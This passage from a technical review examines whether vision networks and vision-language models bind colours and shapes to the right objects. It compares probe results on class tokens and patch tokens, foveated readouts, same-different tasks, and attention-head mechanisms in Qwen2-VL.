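The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the best possible ones, $p$. It can't be negative, so the loss is never below $H(O \mid Z)$, and $H(O)$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the binding information. For the first two pictures, a probe that is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.72 bits. The representation therefore contains at least 0.28 bits of binding information, and a better probe might raise this bound.

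The conditional measure has no such guarantee, because it needs a second probe for the features. A weak object probe makes the estimate too low, but a weak feature probe makes $I(F; Z)$ look too small and the difference too large. The error seems minor in this study, since using the best feature probe the researchers trained on the class token would lower their main estimate for that token from 13.9 bits to 13.6.

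With 64 possible objects, there are too many object codes for a probe to learn a probability for each one. The researchers instead trained a separate probe for each object, gave it the correct labels for the objects earlier in the list, and added up the losses. By the chain rule of probability, this sum is the loss for the whole code. Leaving out the earlier labels raised one probe's loss from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

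### The summary token and the patch tokens

The main test used a frozen DINOv2-Large and artificial images with eight possible colours and eight possible shapes. Each image used six of the colours and six of the shapes, and contained 18 of the 36 resulting combinations, placed at random without overlap. In the test images, the object code had 39.9 bits of uncertainty: 7.0 about which features were present and 32.9 about which colours went with which shapes.

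| Tokens | Probe | Share of binding information | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Class token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Class token | Neural network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The best probe recovered less than half of the binding information from the class token, and a linear probe recovered almost none beyond the features. The paper argues that earlier studies, which found that networks such as CLIP don't bind features reliably, relied too heavily on linear probes. A quadratic probe can multiply a colour score by a shape score. When the researchers made this probe use one set of colour weights for all red objects and one set of shape weights for all squares, its loss rose only from 22.0 to 24.4 bits. Much of the binding in the class token is therefore systematic, with a colour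 part and a shape part that combine in the same way across objects.

The patch probe learns a query for each combination, such as "red square". It compares the query with every patch token from the last layer, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and passes the weighted average to a quadratic readout. When the object was in the image, the largest weight almost always fell on one of its patches.

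The patch result covers only one network and one kind of image. For other comparisons, the researchers used a summary made of the class token and the average of all patch tokens. The table shows what share of the binding information beyond features this summary contained.

| Network | Coloured shapes | Rendered 3D objects | Photographs, colours | Photographs, common attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
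| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224-pixel images | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336-pixel images | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

The share a summary can hold therefore depends on the images, and "less than half" is not a fixed limit. For DINOv2, the share fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as the camera moved lower and the 3D objects hid more of one another. The figures for photographs are the least certain because the calculation assumes that objects occur independently of each other, which is rarely true of real scenes.

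The pixels contain all the binding information, so it is unsurprising that the patch tokens contain nearly all of it. The paper proves that later layers of a network can only preserve or lose this information. The 92.2% result shows that a fairly simple readout can recover it, and a small example shows why this kind of readout works. Suppose each token lists only the features at its own place, in the order red, blue, square, circle. The first picture has the tokens (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the second has (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for both pictures, so averaging erases the difference between them.

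The query (1, 0, 1, 0), for "red" and "square", scores each token. In the first picture the scores are 2 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the weighted average is (0.88, 0.12, 0.88, 0.12). In the second picture both tokens score 1, and the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) again. The readout can tell the pictures apart even though each token is a plain list of features, because each list covers only one location. Location binds the features here, much as it served as a temporary label for individual zebras.

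### One object among fifty

A probe on a summary vector can fail because the network lost the information or because the information is hard to read from a single vector. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) distinguishes between these explanations by freezing the network and changing only the readout.

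Each image contains one target, a circle or triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. A probe has to classify the target's colour and shape, which gives six possible answers. Some of the other objects have the target's colour but a different kind of shape, and some are circles or triangles in a colour that no target has. The researchers made a new version of each image by swapping the target's colour or shape with another object's. This changes how colours and shapes are combined but keeps the number of objects with each colour and each shape the same. A probe succeeds on a pair if it classifies the target correctly in both versions, which random guessing would achieve 2.8% of the time.

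The researchers compared four readouts. The first is the network's own summary vector, and the second is the average of all patch tokens. The third, the foveated readout, uses a single learned query to weight the patches. It is named after the fovea, the small region of sharpest human vision. The fourth, the oracle, averages only the patches on the target, whose location the researchers supply. Each readout feeds a small neural network.

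| Readout | SigLIP | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | 3.2% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Foveated | 93.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Oracle | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The two global readouts did much better on single images. With SigLIP, the average of all patches was right 45% to 66% of the time, depending on the clutter, compared with 17% for guessing. This readout seems to have relied on totals. Its accuracy rose by 28 points when the number of extra objects with the target's shape went from one to three, and fell by 25 points when the number with the other target shape increased by the same amount. The totals are the same in both versions of a pair, so a readout that uses only totals gives the same answer twice and can't be right both times.

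Averaging also dilutes the target. The target is about 28 pixels across and SigLIP's patches are about 14, so it covers the area of roughly four patches out of 729. If $M$ of the $N$ tokens change by $\Delta x$ on average, the overall average changes by

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\Delta x$$

which is about half a percent of the change at the target. Changes in the other objects, meanwhile, all add to the variation in the average. Michalkiewicz and colleagues divided this irrelevant variation by the change that came from editing the target. For the average of SigLIP's patches, the ratio was 7.0 with 10 to 19 other objects and 15.4 with 40 or more. For the foveated readout it stayed near 0.3.

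Averaging all patches can dilute the signal from a small object, even when the task requires no binding. In a second task, every object was black and the probe classified the only target as a circle or a triangle. With SigLIP, the probe solved 59% of pairs from the average of all patches and 94% from the foveated readout, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of the difference in the main task may therefore come from the target's size rather than from binding.

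The difference was smaller on photographs. The researchers asked two questions about two objects of the same category, such as "What color is the above animal?" and the same question about the animal below. With SigLIP, the global readouts answered both correctly about 4% of the time, the foveated readout 17% and the oracle 33%. Wrong colour labels and objects with several colours lower even the oracle's score. This test is also harder for the readout, because the query has to change with the question.

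### How much credit belongs to the probe?

The oracle's score shows that the patches on the target contain its colour and shape, but it is weak evidence of binding because the researchers had already separated the target from everything else. When the target appeared alone in the image, SigLIP's summary vector was also enough for perfect answers.

The foveated probe receives no locations, so it has to find the target itself. But it learns from 6,000 labelled images which colours and shapes make an object a target, and the small example above shows that adding a colour score to a shape score is enough to pick out the right place. The probe selects the place, and the network keeps colour and shape available together there up to the last layer, despite the mixing that attention causes. This is a much weaker claim about the network than saying it represents a red circle as one thing.

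Two controls would show how much the network adds. One is to train the same probes on raw pixels or on an untrained network, which neither study reports. The other is to hold out a combination, for example by training on every target except purple triangles and then testing on those. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* tests its probes on new collections of objects, but the probe for red squares was still trained on many red squares.

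A readout applied to one object's patches may also pick up information about other objects. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, used COCO's outlines to find the patches on two objects in a photograph, such as a dog and a couch, and trained linear probes to name each object's category. The probes could often name one object from patches on the other. The researchers had balanced how often each pair appeared together, so the presence of a dog didn't predict a couch, and attention must have carried the information across. In a transformer trained to name categories, probes identified the main object 84% of the time from a random patch anywhere in the image, compared with 88% from a patch on the object itself. A token on a red square may likewise contain some "blue" from a neighbour, which would make it harder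 to assign features to the right object.

The comparison of class tokens and patches also shows that a summary tends to lose secondary objects. In BLIP, a model trained with images and captions, the class token identified the main object about as well as the object's own patches did (91% and 92%). For the secondary object, accuracy was 66% from the class token and 81% from the object's patches. The large version of CLIP was an exception, as its class token outperformed the object's patches. Naming two categories doesn't require binding, because "dog and couch" is just a list of features, but a summary can't bind features to the couch if it has lost the couch.

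Minor objects can be represented less clearly in their own patches as well as in the summary. Khajuria and colleagues compared secondary objects that BLIP mentioned in its caption with those it left out. Accuracy was 17 points lower for the omitted objects, both with the class token (79% versus 96%) and with the object's own patches (82% versus 99%).

### Global vectors without a trained readout

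Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, test whether 26 pretrained networks bind shape to place. They compare whole images by the cosine similarity of one vector per image, without training a readout. The first image might show a red circle to the left of a green square, and the network has to match it with one of four others. The correct match has the same shapes in the same places but in different colours, such as a blue circle to the left of a yellow square. Of the three wrong images, two swap the shapes' places and one has a circle on both sides.

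Only five of the 26 networks beat the 25% expected from guessing. The best was Barlow Twins, a self-supervised convolutional network, at 44.6%. The three CLIP models scored about 13%. A lack of binding alone doesn't explain such low scores. If a vector encoded only which shapes were present, the correct image would tie with the two swapped ones and the score would be about 33%. Something else, most likely colour, must bias the similarities towards wrong images.

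Chung and Kim write that their results don't show that the information is absent, since they trained no probe. In the images of coloured shapes, CLIP's summary did contain about half of the binding information beyond features, although that test concerned colour and shape and also included the average of the patches. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes CLIP's difficulty to the comparison between image and text. Given an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP must choose between the correct caption and "an orange triangle and a blue square" by cosine similarity, and it treats both captions as unordered collections of concepts. According to the paper, this failure doesn't occur within images or text alone.

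Chung and Kim also looked for a property that predicts success on their task. They made small changes to an image in many directions and measured how strongly the vector responds to each independent direction. If the strengths are $\sigma_i$, the effective number of directions is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Four equal strengths give 4, while strengths of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.6. Across the 26 networks, this number correlated with the matching score at 0.69, but measures of how evenly the vectors themselves spread out did not predict the score. Barlow Twins, whose training penalises redundant entries in the vector, ranked near the top on both this number and the matching score. However, the three networks with the best matching scores are the only ones with the older ResNet-50 design. Without them, the correlation in the published values falls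 to about 0.46, so part of the correlation may come from the architecture.

### What a same-different task adds

Researchers can test whether a network uses the features it has kept together by training the whole network on a task that requires comparing objects and then changing its activity. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) did this with two tasks in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. In the first, the network sees two objects and answers "same" if they match in both colour and shape. In the second, it sees two pairs of objects and answers "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither.

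The first task doesn't require binding, because a list of the image's features shows whether the two objects are the same. They are the same if the list contains only one colour and one shape. For the second task, the network has to keep objects apart. Suppose the first pair is two red squares. The answer is "same" if the second pair is two blue circles, and "different" if it is a blue circle and a red circle, but the feature list is red, blue, square, circle in both cases.

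After this training, networks pretrained with CLIP and DINOv2 reached at least 98% accuracy on new images in both tasks. In CLIP's ViT-Base, patches in the early layers attended mostly to other patches on the same object, with a peak at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked at layer 6 in the first task and layer 5 in the second. In the second task, this was followed by attention between the pairs. Lepori and colleagues call the early attention within objects a perceptual stage and the later attention between objects a relational stage.

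The researchers tested the first stage by swapping features. An image might show a red square and a blue square, so the correct answer is "different". The researchers searched for directions in the tokens that encode colour, took the values along those directions from an object in another image, and inserted them so that both squares should count as the same colour. If the network then answered "same", it was using those directions for colour. The swap worked in the early layers, separately for colour and for shape. From layer 5 on, it did no better than chance, which suggests that the network had already finished reading the features from the objects' own tokens.

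A second intervention tested how general the comparison is. The researchers gave both objects the same artificial colour or shape vector, or two different ones, and checked whether the network's answer changed accordingly. It often did when they added the vectors of two real objects, less often when they took a point between them, and never when they used random numbers. The comparison therefore extends beyond the objects seen in training, but not to arbitrary vectors.

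In the second task, a linear probe could also decode an intermediate judgment, whether each pair matched, from about layer 5 to the end of the network. Adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 made the network act as if the pair didn't match. The same change mostly failed in deeper layers, even though the probe was just as accurate there. A probe can evidently still decode a judgment from tokens that the network no longer uses for it.

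Networks can score well without the two stages, since those pretrained with MAE and the original DINO showed no clear stages but scored 93.4% and 87.7% on the second task. A network without pretraining stayed at chance. To find out what it lacked, the researchers trained new networks from scratch on a limited set of colour-shape combinations, with two additional training signals. One rewarded the network for storing colour and shape in separate parts of each token, and the other for attending within objects first and between them later.

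| Added training signal | First task, new images | Second task, new images | Second task, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Staged attention | 93.9% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either signal was enough for the easy task, but the harder one needed both. A network can therefore fail because it doesn't store the features in a usable form or because it doesn't compare them properly, and its wrong answers alone don't show which. A network can also score well on one kind of image with a solution that fails on others. After training on the simple shapes, DINOv2 was correct on 99.5% of new images in the same style but only 48.0% of realistic 3D scenes, where CLIP reached 93.9%.

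These experiments changed the networks' weights, so they don't show that a frozen network already compares objects. The displays also made it easy to store each object's features together, because each object lay entirely inside a single patch or a block of four patches.

### Why vision-language models mix up objects

A vision-language model passes image tokens from a vision network to a language model, which answers in words. In many of these models, the language model receives all the patch tokens, so a poor summary token can't explain their binding errors.

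*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) documented binding errors in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and other models of the time. In one test, adapted from research on human visual search, the models had to detect a green circle among red circles. They made no errors with up to 50 distractors, because colour alone reveals the target. In another version, they had to detect a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Here green and L are both present whether or not the target is, so the models had to identify which colour belonged to which shape. They were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. People show a similar pattern when they have to respond too quickly to check the objects one by one.

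The number of objects only partly explains the errors. Campbell and colleagues also asked models to describe crowded scenes and counted feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. Models made more errors on scenes with more triplets.

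Campbell and colleagues' counting results are harder to attribute to binding. The models counted well up to about five objects and poorly from six on, and did worst when all the objects had the same colour and shape. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects with overlapping features. But swapping features between identical objects produces no wrong combination, so the models may instead have failed to represent them as separate objects.

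*Visual symbolic mechanisms* traces how one such model, Qwen2-VL, reaches an answer. The researchers showed it an array of objects with a caption that described all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining object. At the last word of the caption, the activity first represented that object's position, most clearly at layer 19, and then its colour and shape in layers 23 to 27. One set of attention heads computes the position, and a later set uses it to retrieve features from the image patches at that position.

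An intervention supports this account. In images of four objects in a 2 × 2 grid, the researchers measured the average difference between the keys of patches at two positions. They added this difference to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's, which swapped the positional parts of the two objects' keys. When they made the swap in layers 21 to 28 and asked for the first object's colour, the model named the second object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. The swap worked much less well in earlier layers or in all layers at once. Earlier layers may use the same positional information to find where the named shape is, in which case swapping in all layers would reverse the answer twice.

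This is one reason a model can answer wrongly even when the patch tokens contain the right features. The model has to find the correct position before it can retrieve anything, and the position signal gets less accurate when objects share features. The paper also reports that binding errors follow failures of these heads, and that correcting the heads' outputs improves the answers.

Making the selection for the model also helps. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* describes a test in which a model given a grid of drawings produced the description "a triangle with an X inside", combining parts of two neighbouring cells. Such errors became much rarer when the experimenters cut the grid into separate images. Michalkiewicz and colleagues mention that a method called VISER also reduces binding errors, by drawing lines across the image and prompting the model to work through it in order.

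However, cutting up the image also changes the vision network's tokens, since a patch in a separate image can't pick up features from the neighbouring cell, so it doesn't isolate the language model's part. To find where an error arises, one could train a localised readout to decode colours and shapes from the patch tokens of a model such as Qwen2-VL, then test it on new images that the model describes wrongly. If the readout correctly decodes a green X where the model wrote "yellow X", the vision network kept the features together and the language model failed to retrieve them. If the readout makes the same mistake, the features may already have mixed in the vision network.
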